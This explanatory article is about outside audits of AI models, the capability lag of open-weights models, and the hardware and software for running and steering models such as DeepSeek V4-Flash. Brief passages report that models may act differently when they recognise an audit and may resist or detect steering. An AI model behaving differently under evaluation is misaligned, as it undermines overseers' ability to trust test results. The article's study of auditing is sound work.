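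Testers can have privileged access without seeing inside a model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic gave METR an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one it released. METR also estimated that AI was speeding up research within the company by a factor of about 1.9. An ordinary API user could not test that early version or make that estimate, though neither requires access to the model's activations.

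In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators on the premises could use the company's own tools for reading and steering its models if the company lets them, but they might only be allowed to exchange text with the models.

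### Whether auditors need more than text

Casper and colleagues argue that text-only access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, because the auditor sees only the failures that their own prompts happen to trigger. An auditor who can use a model's weights and activations can search for failures more efficiently, by calculating which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to failing. They can also look for the cause of a behaviour and fine-tune the model to find abilities that its safety training has hidden.

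For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated Sonnet 4.5 before its release and found low rates of deception. But Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested was partly responsible. Anthropic was able to investigate that kind of explanation by steering the model, and found some support for it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for text-only audits. It treats text-only access as the minimum that any audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being examined. According to the paper, the same audit works on any model, however the developer built it. Text-only access also carries fewer risks than deeper access, and it is easy to question a model many times. The paper also argues that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave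 in practice. On this view, those who want deeper access should explain which audits need it.

The claim about faithfulness is weaker than it was in 2024. An auditor's transcript shows what the model did in the audit, but a model that can tell audits from real use may behave differently when it believes the stakes are real. Internal access doesn't fully solve this, because a steered model differs from the one customers use and, as the deleted files showed, its behaviour may reflect damage from the steering. Another approach is to make the test more realistic. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in trial deployments among its own staff and in simulated settings that it believed the model could not tell from real use, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*. An auditor could do something similar with text alone, but would probably need the developer's help to get realistic material.

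The two positions are also closer than their titles suggest, since access can be both necessary and insufficient. Text-only access is enough to prove that a model will do something harmful, because that takes only one transcript. It provides much weaker evidence that a model won't, so an auditor trying to establish that has good reason to ask for more access. The extra risk depends on how the developer provides it. NDIF's users receive only the values they ask for, never the model's files. A developer could run a similar service for a few auditors, inspect each experiment before running it, and limit how many activations the auditors receive.

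## When open-weights models became strong enough

People who cannot access a closed model's internals can steer an open-weights model instead. Few did, and Goedecke argues this was partly because open models were too weak to be worth steering until very recently. Some uses of steering require a far less capable model than others.

### Four meanings of "strong enough"

A person might call an open-weights model strong enough to steer if any of these is true.

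1. It shows the behaviour they want to change. Nobody can study refusal in a model that never refuses.
2. What they learn from it probably holds for frontier models too.
3. A steered copy can do useful work.
4. For that work, a steered copy is a better choice than a closed model that they can only prompt.

A model that shows a behaviour or does useful work today will keep doing so, but as frontier models improve, it will resemble them less and be a worse substitute for them. Goedecke's test requires a model to compete with the weaker frontier models at agentic coding, which mixes usefulness with competitiveness. A model could fail that test and still be strong enough for most research.

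### Open and closed models at each date

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2-XL in 2019. When Turner and colleagues steered it in 2023, OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-4, so the model was years behind the frontier. Other researchers soon steered Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. GPT-2-XL could only continue a text, but the chat versions of Llama 2 could hold a conversation and refuse requests, so researchers could work on traits such as refusal and flattery.

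Meta's Llama 3.1 405B followed in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that this was the first open model to match GPT-4, more than a year after GPT-4's release. By then, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already well ahead. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The same post calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, but adds that it did not catch up with closed models.

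The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145.6, while GPT-5 had scored 150.0 three months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

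DeepSeek released two V4 models on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash has 284 billion, according to Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*. V4-Flash, the model in Goedecke's post, was the weaker of the two. It scored 40 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, while V4-Pro scored 44. V4-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion weights active per token, and it stood out for being small and fast enough to run on one expensive computer.

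On 31 July, DeepSeek released a much better version, *V4-Flash-0731*, which has the same architecture but was fine-tuned again. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* puts it at 50 points. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agentic work in a command line, rose from 61.8% to 82.7%. Someone who tried V4-Flash in May and found it too weak for coding might have found it good enough in August.

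| Open-weights model | Weights released | Leading closed model | How the open model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 2019, steered in 2023 | GPT-4 (in 2023) | Years behind |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | GPT-4 | Clearly weaker |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About level with GPT-4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1 | Capable at reasoning, but not level |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | GPT-5 | 145.6 against 150.0 on the ECI |
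| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | About level with GPT-5, by CAISI's tests |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Four points below V4-Pro on the Intelligence Index |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 51 against 60 on the Intelligence Index |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 57, about three points below the closed leader |
| V4-Flash-0731 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 50, about ten points below the closed leader |
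| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 against 65 on a rebuilt Intelligence Index |

PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in the autumn so that developers could not train on most of the test. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 points do not mean that it is worse than Kimi K3. The same article reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, so an open-weights model can trail by a wide margin overall and still lead on one kind of task.

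### How far behind the open models are

The time by which the best open-weights model trails the best closed one is the capability lag. For an open model that scores S, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as

lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, so the lag was 3.4 months.

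Most other estimates use the same idea with different tests. Epoch averages over the leading open models of a period. DeepSeek estimated its own position in its technical report on V4, which Willison quotes. CAISI downloads models and tests them on its own servers, as it did for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured only hacking ability, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For general ability, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) starts from METR's measurements of the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a person. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

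| Estimate by | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4-Pro, general ability | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4-Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
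| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Most other estimates of the lag on hacking fall within AISI's range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months on 291 tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, so open models trail by more than the general average on at least one skill besides hacking.

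AISI found that the gap had narrowed since its earlier tests, in which open models released from January to September 2025 trailed by six to ten months. Epoch's average gap grew slightly, from three months to four. Neither change is large compared with the differences between methods, so they do not establish a trend.

### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 had at least five different lags, depending on who tested it and on what.

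| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding comparison | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks and CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

Developers choose which results to publish, and Z.ai's comparison is the most flattering of the five. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding. But on PortBench, CAISI's own private test, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models Z.ai named. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and the result is then run through hidden tests.

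DeepSeek's results show the same pattern. By CAISI's reading, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report put V4-Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about two months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months. CAISI's own tests put V4-Pro level with GPT-5, about eight months behind. On the public coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, V4-Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes a faulty set-up less likely.

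A developer can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or by accident, by training it on the questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts, some of which run them badly. CAISI avoided this by running the models itself.

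Some tests have also become too easy to separate the models. On three sets of school competition mathematics, V4-Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. Averaging such results with harder ones makes two models look closer than they are on difficult work. CAISI reduces this problem by estimating the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each model. In its method, the probability that model i solves task j is

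pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An easy task then says little about which of two strong models is better. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4-Pro solves a certain kind of task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. "Eight months" sounds like a short delay, but it covers a large difference in what the models can do.

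GLM-5.2's standing against closed models also depends on the type of work. It did as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on a simulated network called "The Last Ones". Each short task tests one hacking skill, and the model gets five attempts. The network requires 32 steps without help and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of planning.

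Small choices in testing also affect the results. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a special prompt from Z.ai. AISI did no such tuning for the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

Finally, a gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months, because closed models improve in jumps. Epoch's table gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5). The lag is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, but more than eight counting from GPT-5, the model that Kimi K2.6 beat. Similarly, Epoch reports an average gap of eight points and an average lag of four months, but OpenAI's models took about seven months to gain eight points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro.

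The same problem probably explains why reports from late 2026 seem to conflict. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2, while Raschka puts it only 93 days behind. Both can be right if closed models improved very quickly during the autumn.

Nearly all of these estimates of the lag fall between three and eight months. For difficult agentic work, it is safer to assume a lag in the upper half of that range, because the private tests and the longest tasks mostly give estimates there.

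### Strong enough for research

Open-weights models became strong enough for studying different behaviours at different times. GPT-2-XL was enough for changing the sentiment or topic of a text. Studying refusal required a model trained to refuse, and the Llama 2 chat models met that need in 2023. Steering how a model reasons before it answers required a capable reasoning model, which became available with R1 in January 2025. Goedecke's premise is wrong for these purposes.

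It is harder to judge whether the findings carry over to frontier models. A model that scores close to the frontier is a better guide, because it can at least do most of what frontier models do. Llama 3.1 405B roughly met that condition in July 2024, and R1 met it better six months later. But models with similar abilities can still work differently inside. Kim and Han found that Gemma represented behaviours quite differently from four other models of about the same size.

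A finding may also stop holding as models improve. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* points to signs that models can resist steering and, to a small extent, detect it. A weak push may fail because the model recovers from it, and a strong one may damage the model's abilities. If better models recover more easily, the range of useful strengths could shrink. This is a prediction, but it is a good reason not to assume that a vector's effect on a 9-billion-weight model predicts its effect on Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders could find out only by steering the closed model, which its developer does not allow.

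In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI similarly says that its finding of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on 41 security flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program under attack, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Researchers therefore could not have used Kimi K3 to study how a model represents that skill.

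### The models researchers actually study

If the weakness of open models had held steering back, researchers should have moved to stronger ones as they appeared. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked whether this happened in interpretability research, the wider field that includes much of the work on steering. They took 184 papers from a 2024 review of the field, identified the largest open-weights model in each, and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Where a model had no recorded score, they estimated one from similar models.

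Since February 2023, 60.6% of the papers had used models that scored below 40%, and only a few had used models that scored 70% or more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues accept that a lack of capable open models explains part of this, particularly in the earlier years. But most researchers kept using weak models after better ones came out, and the paper suggests that engineering was a barrier. A laboratory with high-end processors can study models of up to 70 billion weights. To study larger models, researchers have to split them across several machines and adapt their experiments to the split.

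The survey is limited as evidence about Goedecke's claim because it covers almost nothing after Llama 3.1 405B, so it cannot show how researchers responded to an open model of GPT-4's ability. Its team also built NDIF, which gave them a reason to emphasise engineering. A simpler explanation for why many of the papers used small models is that these were enough to answer the question and cost less to run.

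Later research suggests that the preference for small models has lasted. Kim and Han's main comparison, Mishra and colleagues' search for matching prompts, and AxBench all used models of 14 billion weights or fewer, although much stronger open models were available. Weakness was therefore at most a minor reason for researchers not to steer a model, since they steered weak models most.

### Strong enough for real work

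Goedecke's premise is more accurate as a claim about which models engineers would use. Open models could do simple jobs before 2026. For example, Goodfire's staff used a model's features to classify financial text. But few engineers would have replaced their coding assistant with such a model.

Antirez, who wrote DwarfStar, says he has used local models since people first began running them. V4-Flash was the first one he used for serious tasks he would normally have given to Claude or GPT. He considered it much closer to the frontier models he uses online than to a good small local model. He also said it was the first time steering had let him enjoy using a model "with more freedom".

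This is substantial evidence, because antirez had tried the earlier local models and had no obvious reason to prefer DeepSeek's. He was also describing what Goedecke cares about, a steered local model that does an engineer's daily work. But he is one unusually skilled programmer, and he had just built a popular program around the model he was praising. He had not yet run the quality benchmarks he planned for it. He also said that he could write DwarfStar in a week because of GPT-5.5, so he was still using a closed model for at least one demanding job.

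Other observers put the change at about the same time, mostly for larger models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that no one had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. "No one" is surely too strong, but the contrast fits the benchmarks. Epoch gives a more worrying example of skilled work. For six releases of Firefox, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

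No single date marks when open-weights models became strong enough to steer. V4-Pro was stronger than V4-Flash and came out on the same day, and Kimi K2.6 had come out four days earlier. If rented hardware counts, Goedecke's "very recently" should mean the spring of 2026 as a whole. Engineers who wanted to run a model on their own machine had good reason to single out V4-Flash.

### Better than a closed model

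People who steer an open model instead of using a stronger closed one give up some capability. This is rarely worthwhile if a prompt would produce the same behaviour. It is more likely to be worthwhile if the closed model refuses a legitimate task, such as defensive security work, that the open model will help with.

By the summer of 2026, open models were nearly as good as the cheaper closed ones. V4-Flash-0731 came within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the Intelligence Index and cost $0.03 per task through DeepSeek's API, compared with $0.05 for Luna. The models that beat it cost roughly $0.40 to $3, according to a chart Willison (2026) describes in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. AISI found larger savings on its simulated networks, where a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro.

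Those prices are for ordinary API use, so they overstate the advantage for steering. Someone who wants to steer V4-Flash has to pay to run it themselves or pay a host that allows steering.

No open model has been a good substitute for the best closed ones on the hardest work. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the attack once in ten attempts, so the gap is partly one of reliability. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and finds that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Together, these figures imply that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for a task of under eight hours. Steering an open model instead of prompting a closed one is therefore reasonable for everyday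 coding, but a poor choice for a project that takes a skilled person several days.

### Whether strong open weights will keep coming

The lag stays short only while developers keep publishing the weights of their best models, and some have stopped or hesitated. Meta, which made Llama, offered Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026. Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). DeepSeek also released its August update to V4-Pro through an API first. In *35 posts tagged “deepseek”*, Willison thought the weights would likely follow but could not confirm it.

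Other companies have moved toward open weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the French company Mistral published those of Large 4. Raschka's comparison also includes Amazon's open-weights model, Ergo, which was 177 days behind. Mozilla says that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. A developer that trails the leaders has more to gain by giving its model away, because fewer customers would pay for it. The supply of strong open-weights models may therefore depend on some capable companies staying behind.

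Governments could also restrict releases. AISI warns that once a developer publishes weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or prevent people from removing its safeguards. That argument gets stronger as open models get better at hacking. In the US, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to keep studying Chinese models, which he said may be only three to six months behind (Khanna (2026)). More than 20 technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter against premature limits on open weights, according to IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models*. IBM, which publishes its own open-weights models, also signed. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

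The computation needed for training has so far been less of an obstacle than one might expect. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months later and, if both estimates are right, took about an eleventh of the computation to train.

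Chinese developers may find this harder to repeat. According to Tom's Hardware, the US has tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting processors in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases. Closed developers are also making it harder to distil their models, that is, to train another model on their outputs. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. If they do rely on it, a closed developer that hides its model's reasoning protects its lead and slows the supply of models that other people can steer. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could grow to nine months.

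In September, Mozilla's measurements suggested that the gap was narrowing, with the length of task that open models can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Small errors in either rate would change that date a great deal, and both rates cover a period before the restrictions that Tom's Hardware reports.

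If developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow from four months to sixteen within a year. Models already downloaded would still run, so an engineer could keep steering V4-Flash-0731 as a coding assistant. But a researcher would have less and less reason to think that its activations resembled those of the newest closed models.

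## What it takes to run and steer a strong open-weights model

Anyone may download DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but few people own a computer that can run it. Steering it takes enough memory to hold the weights and a program that can change the activations. Mac owners with enough memory had no suitable program for about two weeks after the model's release in April 2026, until DwarfStar provided one. According to *How to Run DeepSeek V4 Flash Locally on Mac*, llama.cpp, which many local AI tools depend on, did not support the model. vLLM and SGLang supported it but needed NVIDIA processors.

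### How much memory the weights take

The calculation is short, because a byte is eight bits:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits each, GPT-2-XL's 1.5 billion weights take 3 billion bytes, or 3 GB.

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 0.75 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
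| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | 142 GB | 71 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | 101 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 800 GB | 400 GB |

A laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold only GPT-2-XL from the table. A 128 GB workstation can hold Llama 3.3 70B at 4 bits, but V4-Flash and Llama 3.1 405B only at 2 bits. A server with eight 80 GB processors has 640 GB, which is enough for V4-Flash at 16 bits but not for Llama 3.1 405B at that precision.

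A running model also needs memory for its KV cache, which stores results from earlier text so the model doesn't have to reprocess that text for every new token. In a standard transformer, the cache for a million tokens would need roughly 180 GB. V4-Flash compresses its cache to 926 MB at 65,536 tokens and would need about 13.4 GB at a million.

### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Two bits can distinguish only four values, so a program stores a shared scale for each group of weights. A group might contain 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.28. If the scale is 0.1 and each weight must be −3, −1, 1 or 3 times the scale, these weights become 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3. No weight is off by more than 0.03, but errors like these throughout a model change its activations and sometimes its answers.

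DeepSeek quantized V4-Flash before releasing it. It lists 4 bits for most of the weights and 8 for nearly all the rest, so running the model doesn't require 568 GB of memory. But even at 4 bits, the model is too big for a machine with 128 GB.

### Why a mixture-of-experts model is fast

In a mixture-of-experts model such as V4-Flash, the feed-forward part of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Vultr's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists 256 routed experts per layer, with 6 used per token. The model therefore uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion weights for any one token.

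These figures are enough to estimate how the weights divide up. Let E be the billions of weights in routed experts and R the billions in everything else, and assume that everything else is active for every token. Then

E + R = 284

(6/256) × E + R = 13

The solution is about 277.5 for E and 6.5 for R, so the routed experts hold about 98% of the weights.

DwarfStar takes advantage of this. It cuts only the routed experts to 2 bits and leaves the rest, such as the attention weights and the router, at higher precision. With everything else at 8 bits, the estimated size is

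277.5 × 2/8 + 6.5 × 8/8 ≈ 76 GB

The actual file is 81 GB, probably in part because the 2-bit formats also store scales. Cutting the rest of the model to 2 bits would save only about 5 GB and would degrade weights that every token uses. antirez credits this "extremely asymmetric" recipe with making 96 or 128 GB of memory enough. On a 96 GB machine, the file leaves 15 GB for the cache, the operating system and everything else, so a million-token conversation would barely fit, if at all.

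The design also makes the model fast, because the machine reads fewer weights from memory for each token. On a machine that reads 400 GB a second, Llama 3.1 405B at 2 bits could produce at most four tokens a second, because every token requires reading all 101 GB of weights. V4-Flash requires only about 8 GB per token under DwarfStar's recipe, so its limit is about 49 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower. *DwarfStar* reports 27 tokens a second for a short prompt on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip, and 14 for a longer prompt on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine.

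Speed depends much more on the active weights than on the total. On a Mac Studio with 512 GB, V4-Flash produced 27 tokens a second and V4-Pro produced 9.6. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total weights and 3.8 times as many active weights as V4-Flash, but it was only 2.9 times slower, even with a longer prompt.

All the experts still have to be stored, because the next token may need different ones. DwarfStar can keep some of them on a Mac's solid-state drive and load them when the router chooses them, so a 64 GB MacBook can run V4-Flash, but more slowly. Engineers can also divide the layers between two computers. With two MacBooks joined by a Thunderbolt cable, generation fell from 31 to 25 tokens a second. In a separate comparison of connections, generation ran at 11 tokens a second over WiFi and under 4 over the internet.

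A host serving many users saves less memory traffic this way. If the router chose experts at random, 30 tokens processed together would use about half the experts in each layer, so the host would have to read far more of the model at each step. The saving is therefore greatest for a person running the model alone, which is how most engineers would steer it.

### The model called Flash got bigger

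The hardware that was enough for V4-Flash in May was not enough for its successor in September.

| Release | Total weights | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| V4-Flash-0731, July 2026 | 284 or 304 billion | 13 billion |
| V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a memory module | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing |

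NVIDIA (2026) lists 304 billion weights for the July release, while noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives 284 billion and suggests that the larger count includes a module for speculative decoding. This module predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the predictions in one run. DwarfStar offers V4-Flash's module as a separate file of about 6 GB. If the module accounts for the 20 billion extra weights, the file uses 2.4 bits per weight. That is close to DwarfStar's compression of the experts, so noze's explanation is plausible, and either way the main model did not grow.

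*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that V4.1-Flash, a different model from V4-Flash, performs better overall and has a cache about a quarter of the size. But its 552 billion main weights alone would take 138 GB at 2 bits each, too much for a 128 GB machine. DeepSeek designed it to be cheap to serve to many users rather than to fit on one person's computer.

Other developers have partly filled the gap. By September, *DwarfStar* could run Qwen3.8 Flash Next on Macs with 64 GB of memory. Local steering therefore depends on whether some developer keeps releasing strong models small enough to run on such machines, as well as on how strong the best open-weights model is.

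### Whether steering survives quantization

An engineer who steers V4-Flash on a 128 GB machine uses a 2-bit quantized copy. Quantization could weaken the model or shift its activations so that a steering vector no longer works.

*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) measured both effects on four open-weights models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Bhandari and Wade made steering vectors separately from 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of each model, then compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity to the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 for the 8-bit vectors and 0.945 to 0.990 for the 4-bit vectors. The lowest figure corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees, so the direction changes little.

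They also tested whether steering does more damage to a quantized model. For three of the models, they set the steering strength in each copy so that the sentiment of its text shifted by the same amount, then counted how many school mathematics problems the steered copy still solved. Steering reduced accuracy about as much in the 8-bit copies as in the 16-bit ones, to within three percentage points. The 4-bit result was inconclusive, although the average showed no extra loss.

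Without any steering, quantization hurt Mistral-7B more than the other three models. Mistral-7B solved 54.5% of the problems at 16 bits and 36.5% at 4 bits, while the others lost five points or fewer. An engineer should test the quantized copy before steering it, because a good benchmark score for the original may not apply.

Bhandari and Wade also steered the length of the models' reasoning. They could shorten it by only 12 to 30%, depending on the model, before the models began to return empty answers. The empty answers began at roughly the same steering strengths at every precision, so the limit seems to come from the steering method or the models, not from quantization.

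A vector found on a full-precision model can also work on a quantized copy. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) used steering to reduce toxic language in two models of about 2 billion weights each. Toxicity on 4-bit copies was not significantly higher with difference-of-means vectors from the full-precision models than with vectors made on the copies themselves. The test was not designed to prove that the two sets of vectors work equally well, so a small increase is still possible. If the result holds for larger models, someone could rent a server for a few hours to find a vector, then use it at home on a quantized copy.

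Neither experiment went below 4 bits. DwarfStar avoids the transfer problem because its script finds the direction by running the prompts through the compressed model itself. Its verbosity example is also some evidence that steering works on a heavily quantized V4-Flash. When asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote about half as much as usual at a scale of −1, and 171 words instead of 136 at a scale of 2. A scale of 1 only removes the succinctness component, while a scale of 2 reverses it, which may be why the answer grew so much more at 2. This is only one prompt, and nobody has compared the result with the same vector's effect at higher precision.

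Goedecke's argument depends more on how much ability V4-Flash loses at 2 bits. DwarfStar's developers say the 2-bit versions work well in coding agents and call tools reliably, but the published benchmark scores that make V4-Flash look strong enough do not show how well the 2-bit copy performs.

### Why fast programs hide activations

People who serve models to many users usually run them with a program such as vLLM, which is designed to generate as many tokens as possible on each processor. Ko and Chen (2026) say in *vLLM Hook v0* that vLLM prevents activation steering by limiting access to a model's internal states. Operators have the weights on their own machines, but vLLM has no place to attach a hook that would read or change those states.

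The optimizations that make an inference program fast can stop hooks from working. The program may merge several steps into one, so that the intermediate values never reach the main memory, where a hook could read them. It may also record the sequence of operations for one token and replay it for the next, which doesn't rerun the Python code of an ordinary hook. When requests are processed in a batch, a hook also has to pick out the rows of numbers that belong to the request it should steer.

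Several add-ons now restore access to a model's internal states. Ko and Chen's vLLM-Hook lets the user specify in a configuration file which states to read or change. Ko told IBM that the tool could help a bank whose assistant occasionally recommended a rival's product, by finding and correcting the part of the model responsible. She said this came at "almost no additional cost", but that is her description of her own tool, not a measurement. *DMI* reads activations with hooks that still work when the program replays recorded operations.

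*vLLM-Lens* can steer some requests in a batch while treating others differently, and it works across several processors or machines. Its developers gave up flexibility for speed, so a user who wants a new kind of hook has to edit the source code. They recommend NNsight, the program behind NDIF's remote experiments, to people who need more flexibility, which probably includes researchers trying many kinds of intervention. A vLLM add-on would be more useful to a company that had settled on one vector.

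A program that supports steering may not be able to steer every model it runs. In July 2026, DwarfStar could run GLM 5.2 but could not steer it.

### Steering across several processors

When a model is too large for one processor, engineers often split each table of weights among several. Each processor computes part of a layer's result, and the system adds the parts together. If steering code adds the vector αv to each of four processors' parts, the total contains 4αv, four times the intended amount. The code should add the vector once, after the system has combined the parts.

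*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system of this kind built on one machine with four 48 GB processors. Together they have 192 GB of memory, enough to hold Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits. The system wraps selected layers in code that records or changes their activations while the model generates its answer, so it does not need to run the model again.

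Changing activations takes almost no extra memory, but recording them can take a lot. For a 1,500-token answer from the 70B model, which has 80 layers and a stream of 8,192 numbers, one recording per layer comes to

1,500 × 80 × 8,192 ≈ 983 million numbers

At two bytes each, that is about 2 GB. Desai and colleagues recorded three kinds of activation, for a total of nearly 6 GB.

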